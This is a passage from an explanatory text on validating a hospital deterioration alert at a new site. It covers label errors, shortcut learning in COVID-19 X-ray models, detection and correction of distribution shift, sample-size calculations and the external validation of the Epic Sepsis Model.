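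### Wrong labels

A test score can also be wrong because the labels in the test set are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used a model's predictions to flag labels that looked doubtful, then showed flagged cases to five paid workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

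On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, then a standard test for image recognition, it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the model did not flag. The workers rejected about half of the flags, so correcting every flagged label automatically would have introduced many new errors.

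Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets where Northcutt and colleagues tested this. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and gave the right labels less often. The researchers calculated that a small ImageNet model would overtake a larger one if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent. The models are old now, but a developer who chooses between two versions of the alert by their scores on A's labels also risks picking the one that has better learned A's mistakes.

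Label errors distort results most when the outcome is rare. In a hypothetical test with 500 real deteriorations and 9,500 stable patients, the alert catches 80% of the deteriorations and fires for 15% of the stable patients. If the records wrongly mark 2% of the stable patients as having deteriorated, that adds 190 false cases, and the alert fires for only about 28 of them. Its measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 62% (428/690), although the alert itself hasn't changed.

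To estimate how many labels are wrong, B can ask two clinicians to review a random sample of stays without seeing the original label or the model's prediction. B should sample the "yes" and "no" labels separately, since an ordinary random sample would contain few deteriorations. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the error rate precisely. If the clinicians reviewed 100 stays labelled "no" and found three deteriorations, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from 0.6% to 8.5%. A's 9,500 stays with that label could then include between about 60 and 810 missed deteriorations.

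Reviewing the stays where the model most disagrees with the label finds errors faster, but B should not correct only those errors and then recalculate the score. That would remove the label errors that lower the model's score and leave the ones that raise it.

### Shortcuts from mixed sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a model could score well by learning to recognise the source.

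DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to see what they learned. The COVID-negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The positive images came from a collection of 408, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The models did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The researchers had kept each patient's images on one side of the split, so leakage between patients did not cause the drop.

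X-rays usually carry a small marker labeling the left or right side of the body, and the marker's style differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The models also responded to the position of the patient's shoulders.

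Using similar sources reduced the opportunity for shortcuts but did not remove it. Models trained on positive and negative images from the Valencia region also did well on their own test data but poorly on the American set. A good result at a new hospital would not prove that a model had learned to recognise disease either. The models could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray at both old and new sites, so a model could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at a new site if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places.

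Other researchers found different shortcuts in similar data. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how some teams unknowingly used children's chest scans as the healthy comparison group, so their models learned to tell adults from children. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can serve as shortcuts on their own. The X-ray studies are better evidence of the problem than the often-repeated story about a military neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. That story has no confirmed source.

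The alert could also learn a shortcut. If A had too few cases of deterioration and had added some from a partner hospital that records pulse every minute instead of every hour, the model might have learned to treat frequent readings as a sign of deterioration.

To test for this, B's team can train a second model to predict which hospital each patient came from, using only patients with the same outcome. Otherwise, if deterioration is more common at one hospital, the model could score well by detecting deterioration instead of traces of the hospital. An AUC near 0.5 suggests the inputs contain little trace of the source. A high AUC means a shortcut is available, though the alert may not be using it. The team can then test the alert within each hospital, as long as each has patients with both outcomes. If its AUC is 0.90 on the combined data but 0.60 within each hospital, most of its apparent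 skill comes from telling the hospitals apart. The remedy is to collect patients with both outcomes from the same hospitals in the same way, because no adjustment can separate the disease from the source when the two always occur together.

### Records that people use

All of these tests depend on knowing which patient, date, device and hospital each case came from, and vendors publish little of this. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Of these summaries, 53% gave no sample size, 82% did not report the number of sites, and 96% omitted patient demographics. The median reported sample size was 300.

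Reporting may have improved a little since then. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. The gaps remain after a device goes on sale. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, the FDA's database of reported harms and malfunctions contains nothing about the size or representativeness of the data behind a device. Manufacturers may have fuller records than they publish, so B should ask for them before signing a contract.

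A common objection to requiring more documentation is that it would only produce more paperwork, and there is good evidence for this. The database that Ramadan and colleagues studied is unusually well documented, and its documentation explicitly warns against using a stay's diagnosis codes to predict what happens during that stay, but 37 studies did so anyway. People also tend to leave out problems with their data. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* found that every study it evaluated described how the data were collected, but 69% did not report known problems with data quality. Research cited by Peng and colleagues found that the people who write model cards and datasheets often lack a clear purpose or any incentive from their organisation.

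Kapoor and Narayanan try to address this with a model info sheet of 21 questions, which requires researchers to argue why each type of leakage is absent instead of ticking a box. They believe it would have exposed errors in all four civil war papers that readers could not have found from the published text. They admit that a researcher can fill in the sheet falsely, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

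So the objection is a reason to connect each entry to a check that someone other than the entry's author carries out. It is also a reason to keep the version for clinicians short. In interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, nine of 18 radiologists wanted to know which patients an AI tool had been trained on, but most did not feel they needed full technical details. Nurses at B might get half a page on whose records were used to train the alert and which patients were not included, while the validation team works from the full record. B could also write into the contract that a blank entry counts as a failed check until the vendor fills it in or explains why it can't.

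## Checking for distribution shift

Hospital B can use hospital A's provenance record to compare the data behind the invented alert with data on its own patients. The two will differ, because no two hospitals treat the same mix of people in the same way. B has to find out how they differ, whether the differences make the alert perform worse, and whether it can correct for them.

### Three kinds of shift

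Let x stand for a patient's inputs, such as age and breathing rate, and y for the outcome. P(x, y) is the probability of each combination of the two, and it can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the risk for a patient with given inputs, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome. Each kind of shift is named for the part that changes.

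In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, hospital B might have more patients over 80 than hospital A, but an 82-year-old with the same readings has the same risk at either one.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January it suddenly classifies 5% of patients as having the disease. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but many more people have it. The true rate may be above 5%, because the model was trained on data with few cases and will underestimate the risk when it is uncertain.

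In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained before there were vaccines to predict COVID-19 deaths. After vaccination became widespread, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk for patients whose inputs matched those of earlier patients. The kind of shift depends on the model's inputs. If they had included vaccination status, and the training data had included some vaccinated patients, the same event could have been a covariate shift.

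Concept shift is a particular danger for models that rely on a hospital's routines. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) describes a hypothetical deterioration alert that performs well partly because of when staff order laboratory tests and how often they monitor patients. Its performance drops sharply at a second hospital with different routines, although human physiology is the same. A real model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays shows how strong this reliance can be. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's AUC was 0.78 on ordinary test images. It fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order.

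### Why inputs alone are not enough

Before deployment, the deployment site might have plenty of inputs but few reliable outcomes. Inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift, which is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. For example, 30% of patients at each of two hospitals might breathe fast. At the first hospital, 12% of these patients deteriorate, but at the second only 4% do, because nurses treat them at once. A model trained at the first hospital would overestimate these patients' risk threefold at the second. If the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, no test that compares only inputs can detect the difference, even with a million patients.

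Researchers test their methods on artificial data in which P(x) stays fixed while P(y | x) changes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes five families of such data streams. Even when outcomes are available, testing each column separately can miss the change, because the overall rate of the outcome may also stay the same. Detecting it then requires examining inputs and outcomes together.

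### The checks, from cheapest to most demanding

B can start with schema and range checks, which need no statistics. These confirm that every input exists at B, in the same units and with the same categories. If the model expects Celsius, for example, a range check will flag a Fahrenheit reading of 98.6, because 98.6°C is impossible in a living patient. B should also compare how often values are missing at each site. If A's nurses left out 12% of breathing rates and B's leave out 40%, the alert will often be based on filled-in averages.

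Next, B can test each input separately. For a numerical input such as pulse, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the hospitals in the share of patients at or below any one value. If 62% of A's patients but 55% of B's have a pulse of 80 or less, and no other value gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.07. That is significant at the 5% level with 1,000 patients from each hospital but not with 500. For a categorical input such as type of admission, the chi-squared test compares the counts in each category.

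Running many tests produces false alarms. With 40 independent inputs and no real shift, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an input counts as shifted only if its p-value is at most 0.125%. The tests also assume independent cases, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out in its guide to choosing among them. Hourly readings from one patient resemble one another, so B should use one reading per patient.

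The population stability index, or PSI, measures the size of a shift instead of its significance. It divides an input into bands and adds up (b − a) × ln(b/a), where a and b are the shares of A's and B's patients in each band. With invented figures for breathing rate:

| Breaths per minute | A | B | b − a | ln(b/a) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | 10% | 5% | −0.05 | −0.693 | 0.035 |
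| 14–15 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 16–18 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19–21 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 22 or more | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.08 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as minor and one above 0.25 as major. The rule does not account for sample size. With five bands and 100 patients from each hospital, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.08 on average, compared with about 0.0008 with 10,000 patients from each. PSI also becomes infinite if a band is empty at one hospital, so analysts usually merge such bands.

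None of these checks would notice a change in how inputs go together. Perhaps a fast pulse usually accompanies low blood pressure at A but not at B, although each reading has the same distribution at both. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a function called a kernel, which scores the similarity of two records from 0 to 1:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

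If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, B can shuffle the records between the hospitals a thousand times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high. This takes a lot of computation for large datasets, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records.

Finally, B can train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart, as in the earlier test for shortcuts but without using outcomes. If it does clearly better than guessing, the data differ. The classifier also picks out the records most typical of B, which a clinician can read.

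MMD and the classifier need individual records from both hospitals in one place, and privacy rules may prevent A from sharing them. For PSI, A only has to send the share of patients in each band.

### How well the tests detect shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on two standard collections of small images. They added noise, rotated images, removed some of one class and made other changes, then counted how often each method noticed. These are some of their results, by number of new images:

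| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's own outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Classifier that tells the datasets apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall compared the model's outputs on old and new data. It is also one of the easiest, since B only has to run the alert on its own patients and compare the predicted probabilities with A's. With 1,000 images, this method detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones.

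*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reproduced the detection rates for the KS and MMD tests, but the ranking does not hold everywhere. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried several methods on three shifts known to make models worse. With 50 new cases, the methods raised the alarm this often:

| Method | Heart disease records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
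|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the model's own outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier that tells the datasets apart | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier was the best method for heart disease and useless for the photographs. Detectron and D3M, which Nguyen and colleagues propose, look for disagreement between models. Models that fit the old data equally well tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on cases where the old data don't determine the answer. D3M samples many plausible versions of a model's last layer and records how much they disagree with the model's usual predictions on held-out old data. It raises an alarm if the disagreement on new data is higher than nearly all of those values. Its results on the heart disease records varied widely between runs. Like the other methods, it can't detect a concept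 shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

All these tests need a batch of cases, so they can't warn staff about one unusual patient. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes batch tests from methods that score each case individually. B could use a batch test before launch and a per-patient score afterwards.

### A significant difference may be harmless

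With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose B's patients are 0.6 years older than A's on average, the standard deviation is 17 years, and each hospital contributes 50,000 patients. The standard error of the gap is 17 × √(2/50,000) = 0.108 years, so z is about 5.6. If there were no true difference in average age, a gap this large would occur only about twice in 100 million samples. But even if each year of age raised the odds of deterioration by 3%, an extra 0.6 years would only raise a 5% risk to 5.1%. With only 500 patients from each hospital, even a two-year gap would give a z of 1.9, below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

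Real data contain many harmless shifts. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had assumed the split was random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. In another collection, photographs taken from opposite sides of the objects were clearly different, but the model recognised the objects equally well from either side.

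Nguyen and colleagues found the same in hospital records. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on the admissions from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the tests it was compared with. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, performance dropped clearly and every method detected it.

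To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to find the new cases that look least like the old data, then having an expert label some of these and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labeling 0.1% to 1% of the new cases.

A small shift can also do serious harm. If 0.5% of B's patients breathe through a tube in the neck and A had none, the overall distributions would barely differ, yet the alert might fail for all of these patients. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) warn that a system with 99% accuracy can have severe faults hidden in the remaining 1% (*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*). B therefore also needs to ask its clinicians which kinds of patients would have been rare at A.

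### When deterioration is rarer at hospital B

In the invented example, B's records show that patients deteriorate in 2% of admissions, compared with 5% at A. Suppose this is a pure label shift, meaning that patients who deteriorate look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients who stay stable. The alert then still has a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 15% and the same AUC as at A.

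The alert nevertheless stops being worthwhile at B. Of 10,000 admissions there, 200 include a deterioration, and the alert catches 160 of them. It also fires for 1,470 of the 9,800 stable patients. Only 10% of alerts are correct, and net benefit is 0.0160 − 0.1470/9, or −0.0003, so B would do slightly better with no alerts.

The remedy follows from Bayes' rule. For a patient with inputs x:

odds of deterioration = [P(x | deteriorates) / P(x | stable)] × [P(deteriorates) / P(stable)]

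Under label shift, the first ratio is the same at both hospitals. The second is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 at A and 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 at B. B should therefore multiply the odds from A's model by 0.0204/0.0526, or 0.388. A prediction of 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.388 gives odds of 0.043, or a risk of about 4%.

B still wants to alert at a true risk of 10%. This corresponds to an old score with odds of 0.111/0.388 = 0.287, or a probability of 0.22. B can correct every score and keep the threshold at 0.10, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 0.22. Both produce the same alerts, but correcting the scores would be better for nurses who see them.

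If the higher threshold has a sensitivity of 55% and a false positive rate of 6%, the results per 10,000 admissions are:

| | A, threshold 0.10 | B, threshold 0.10 | B, threshold 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 400 | 160 | 110 |
| False alerts | 1,425 | 1,470 | 588 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 22% | 10% | 16% |
| Net benefit | 0.0242 | −0.0003 | 0.0045 |

Raising the threshold removes alerts for 50 patients who deteriorate and 882 who do not. Only 5% of these patients deteriorate, so at B's exchange rate they were not worth alerting for. But the alert is now worth much less at B than it was at A, and it misses nearly half of the patients who deteriorate. If B requires a sensitivity of at least 75%, it can't use this threshold and may need a better model.

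The correction would be a mistake if the cause were covariate shift. B might have fewer deteriorations because its patients are healthier in ways that the model's inputs capture. The original predictions would still be right, and the threshold should stay at 0.10. B can distinguish the two cases by averaging the model's predictions over its own patients. Under covariate shift, a well-calibrated model's predictions would average about 2%, matching the true rate. Under label shift, they would average more than that. For example, if predictions at A averaged 0.29 for patients who deteriorated and 0.037 for the others, the average at B would be 0.02 × 0.29 + 0.98 × 0.037, or 4.2%. An average between the two values suggests a mixture, in which case B should recalibrate the model on its own outcomes.

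Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new rate of an outcome when nobody has recorded it. At B, the alert would fire for 16.3% of admissions. If r is the unknown rate of deterioration, and the model still has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 15%, then 0.163 = 0.80r + 0.15(1 − r), which gives r = 0.013/0.65, or 2%. The method works even with an inaccurate or badly calibrated model, as long as the sensitivity and false positive rate differ. For rare outcomes, though, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false positive rate at B were really 16% and the rate of deterioration were still 2%, the alert would fire for 17.3% of admissions, and a calculation that assumed 15% would give r as 3.5%.

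### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods try to predict how well a model will perform on new data without any labels. One of them, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was right on 90% of old cases, the threshold is set so that 90% of them are above it. If 80% of new cases are above that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 80%. Other methods measure how often separately trained models agree, or how far the distribution of predictions has moved.

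All of them rely on assumptions that nobody can check without labels. Lipton and colleagues note that correcting for a shift is impossible without assuming something about what stays the same. The alert shows how a reasonable estimate can fail. If the predictions averaged 0.35 for A's true alerts and 0.18 for its false ones, B's alerts at the old threshold would average 0.20. Anyone who trusted the model's confidence would expect a fifth of B's alerts to be correct, but only a tenth were.

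The largest comparison so far, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested ten of these methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, such as added blur, which earlier studies had mostly used. They generally failed on natural shifts, such as a different camera location or a new way of collecting data. The methods might still help a lender, who waits months or years to learn whether borrowers repay. B has little reason to rely on them, because it can find out within a day whether a patient deteriorated.

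### Finding the cause of a drop

Once B has outcomes, it can investigate why the alert does worse there. Suppose half of A's deteriorating patients are surgical and half are medical, and the alert misses 10% of the surgical patients and 30% of the medical patients, or 20% overall. At B, a quarter of deteriorating patients are surgical and the rest are medical, and the alert misses 10% of the surgical patients and 40% of the medical patients, or 32.5% overall.

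To divide the increase of 12.5 points, B can combine its own mix of patients with A's miss rates. This gives 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%, or 25%. The mix then accounts for 5 points, and the higher miss rate among medical patients accounts for the other 7.5. B could also combine A's mix with its own miss rates. That also gives 25%, but the miss rate then accounts for 5 points and the mix for 7.5. Both answers are valid because part of the increase comes from the two changes together. An analyst should report both results or their average.

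The calculation also requires A to have treated enough patients of each type, because A's data can't show how the alert would have performed on types of patients A never treated.

Van Calster and colleagues describe 104 models for predicting cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on new data. After researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, it was 0.68. About a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank, rather than from errors in what the models had learned. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a more detailed method, SHIFT, which tests whether changes in the inputs or in the outcomes given those inputs explain a drop, and looks for the subgroups and variables involved.

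The remedy depends on the cause. If B has a different mix of patients, it may be enough to adjust expectations of the model's performance there. A higher miss rate among medical patients is a reason to check how B's medical wards record their observations, and perhaps to retrain the model.

### Drift over time

These checks need to be repeated because patients and treatments keep changing. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They then tested the models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

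The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with AUCs of roughly 0.75. But all of them increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, multiplying the predicted odds by 0.79 would have corrected this. Davis and colleagues found that the relationships between the inputs and the outcome had changed too, which affected some types of model more than others. The random forest and the neural network stayed better calibrated than the regression models.

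Later evidence does not consistently favour machine learning. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that a regression method that keeps coefficients small drifted about as little as a random forest when predicting death. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmissions in which ordinary logistic regression kept its calibration over time better than tree-based models did. Adjusting to the local population may matter more than the choice of method. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reviews newer kidney models and concludes that simple models and local recalibration improve performance at new hospitals more than complex designs do.

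EuroSCORE, a model for predicting deaths after heart operations, is a more extreme case. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. There was a covariate shift, because patients had become older and their inputs indicated higher risk. There was also a concept shift, because patients with the same inputs had become more likely to survive. The model's AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed these changes.

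Calibration can also drift without affecting decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found some drift in models for sepsis and delirium, but decision curves showed no loss of clinical usefulness. B should therefore recalculate net benefit at its own threshold each time it checks calibration.

### Whether better training avoids the problem

Vendors may say that they trained a model to withstand distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and later satellite photographs. Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data than on familiar data. One model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Training methods designed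 for distribution shift did not close the gap.

These results do not show how often shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where it dropped. They left out several realistic shifts that made no appreciable difference, including changes of location when recognising objects on roads and changes of product type when judging the tone of reviews.

Later benchmarks show similar results. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reports that careful ordinary training can match or beat many specialised methods on the image benchmark DomainBed. Newer and larger models still perform worse on shifted data. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading models that handle both images and text, and all scored significantly lower on its hard set of unfamiliar driving scenes. The benchmark used a scoring model to select its shifted images, so the drop reflects difficult cases more than typical ones.

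*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the most relevant recent evidence for records like a hospital's, tested nine large models, pre-trained for data in tables, on shifts in credit, voting and childhood lead exposure. Performance on familiar data was related to performance on shifted data, as it was with older methods. B would therefore do better to choose a model with strong results on familiar data and measure its performance on B's own patients than to pay extra for a claim of robustness.

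## Testing performance before release

Hospital B now has to measure how the invented alert performs on its own patients. It should start with the cheap tests, because a model that fails one of them doesn't need the expensive ones. From cheapest to most expensive, they are roughly:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from A | The model works on other patients at A | How it works at B |
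| Later data from A | Its performance lasted beyond the training years | How it works at B |
| Past records from B | How well it ranks B's patients, and how many alerts it would send | Whether the inputs arrive in time on a live ward |
| Stress tests | How it behaves in chosen situations, including rare ones | How often those situations occur |
| Silent trial | Its accuracy on live data | Whether staff respond well to it |
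| Limited release | How staff on a few wards respond | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomised trial | Its effect on patients | Whether the effect will last, or hold at other hospitals |

External validation means testing a model on records from a hospital that was not involved in building it. A silent trial runs the system on live cases while hiding its outputs from the people who make the decisions.

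### Fixing the pass marks first

B's validation team should write down its pass marks (acceptance criteria) before it sees any results. Suppose the alert really catches 72% of deteriorating patients at B, and the pass mark is 75%. In a test with 246 deteriorations, the result would be 75% or more by chance about 15% of the time. If the team could choose afterwards among five independent ways of counting, such as different time windows, the chance that at least one would pass is about 55%. The true figure would be lower because real alternatives overlap, but choosing afterwards would still give a failing model extra chances to pass.

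The team therefore has to fix the definitions and the alert threshold along with the numbers. Its criteria (all invented) might be:

| Measure | Pass mark | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients with an alert in the 24 hours before | At least 75% | Silent trial |
| Net benefit, with a miss nine times as bad as a false alert | Above zero | Silent trial |
| Visits the alerts would require | At most 20 a day | Silent trial |
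| Observations that reach the model within five minutes | At least 99% | Silent trial |
| Alerts after which a nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes | At least 90% | Limited release |

B expects the first two criteria to conflict, with a threshold of 0.10 passing only the first and 0.22 passing only the second. If no threshold in between passes both, the alert fails. Writing the criteria down beforehand makes it harder to decide after a failure that a lower sensitivity was enough all along.

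*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents software that links each requirement to a measure, a pass mark and a test. In the paper's example, an image service must not give a diagnosis when the picture quality is too poor. This requirement becomes a limit on blur, and the test checks whether the service rejects every picture in a blurred set. By default, the software treats a requirement with no test result as inconclusive, not as a pass. B should adopt the same rule, because a busy team can easily mistake a test nobody ran for one that found no problems.

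### How many cases a test needs

To estimate a proportion near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a test needs about this many cases:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246. All 246 must be deteriorations, because sensitivity is the share of deteriorations that the model detects. At Hospital B, where 2% of admissions include a deterioration, collecting that many would take about 12,300 admissions, or about six months if B admits 2,000 adults a month. Hospital A, with a rate of 5%, would need 4,920 admissions.

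Even 246 deteriorations may be too few to settle whether the alert passes. If it catches exactly 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 85%, so its lower end just reaches the pass mark. But a model with a true sensitivity of 80% will score below 80%, and so fail, in about half of such tests. To give such a model an 80% chance of having its whole interval above 75%, B needs more than 500 deteriorations, or over 25,000 admissions.

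Rare failures need a different calculation. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 pages go to the wrong ward, B needs about 3,000 pages without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n pages would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 pages. In general, the upper limit after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. If one page goes to the wrong ward, B needs about 4,740 pages in total. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 100,000, B would need 300,000 cases without a failure, or more than 12 years of admissions. Testing can't rule out a harm that rare, so B has to limit the damage through the design of the system.

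Small groups of patients cause the same difficulty. If 5% of B's patients are on dialysis and deteriorate at the usual rate, the 12,300 admissions will include about 12 dialysis patients who deteriorate. Catching ten of the 12 gives a sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 98%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about ten years. B could collect old records of dialysis patients, pool results with other hospitals, or exclude these patients until it has better evidence.

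Both formulas also assume that cases are independent and share the same failure rate. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object to the second assumption in tests of driving systems, which are more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. If 2,900 of 3,000 clean cases came from clear weather and 100 from heavy rain, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.1% for all cases together but 3% for rain. They propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, which shows where the evidence is limited. For the alert, B could separate day from night and medical from surgical wards.

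### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside the company had tested it properly. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals were soon using it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria or by diagnosis codes combined with physical signs, and found it in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

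Wong, Otles and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model would have sent alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, since it identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

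Most of the gap between the two AUCs seems to come from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh said that Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but that its analysis was not wrong.

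Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had not tuned the model as hospitals do before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients that, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

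A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. Finding the 183 patients would have been a real benefit, but it would have taken 38 alerts to find each one.

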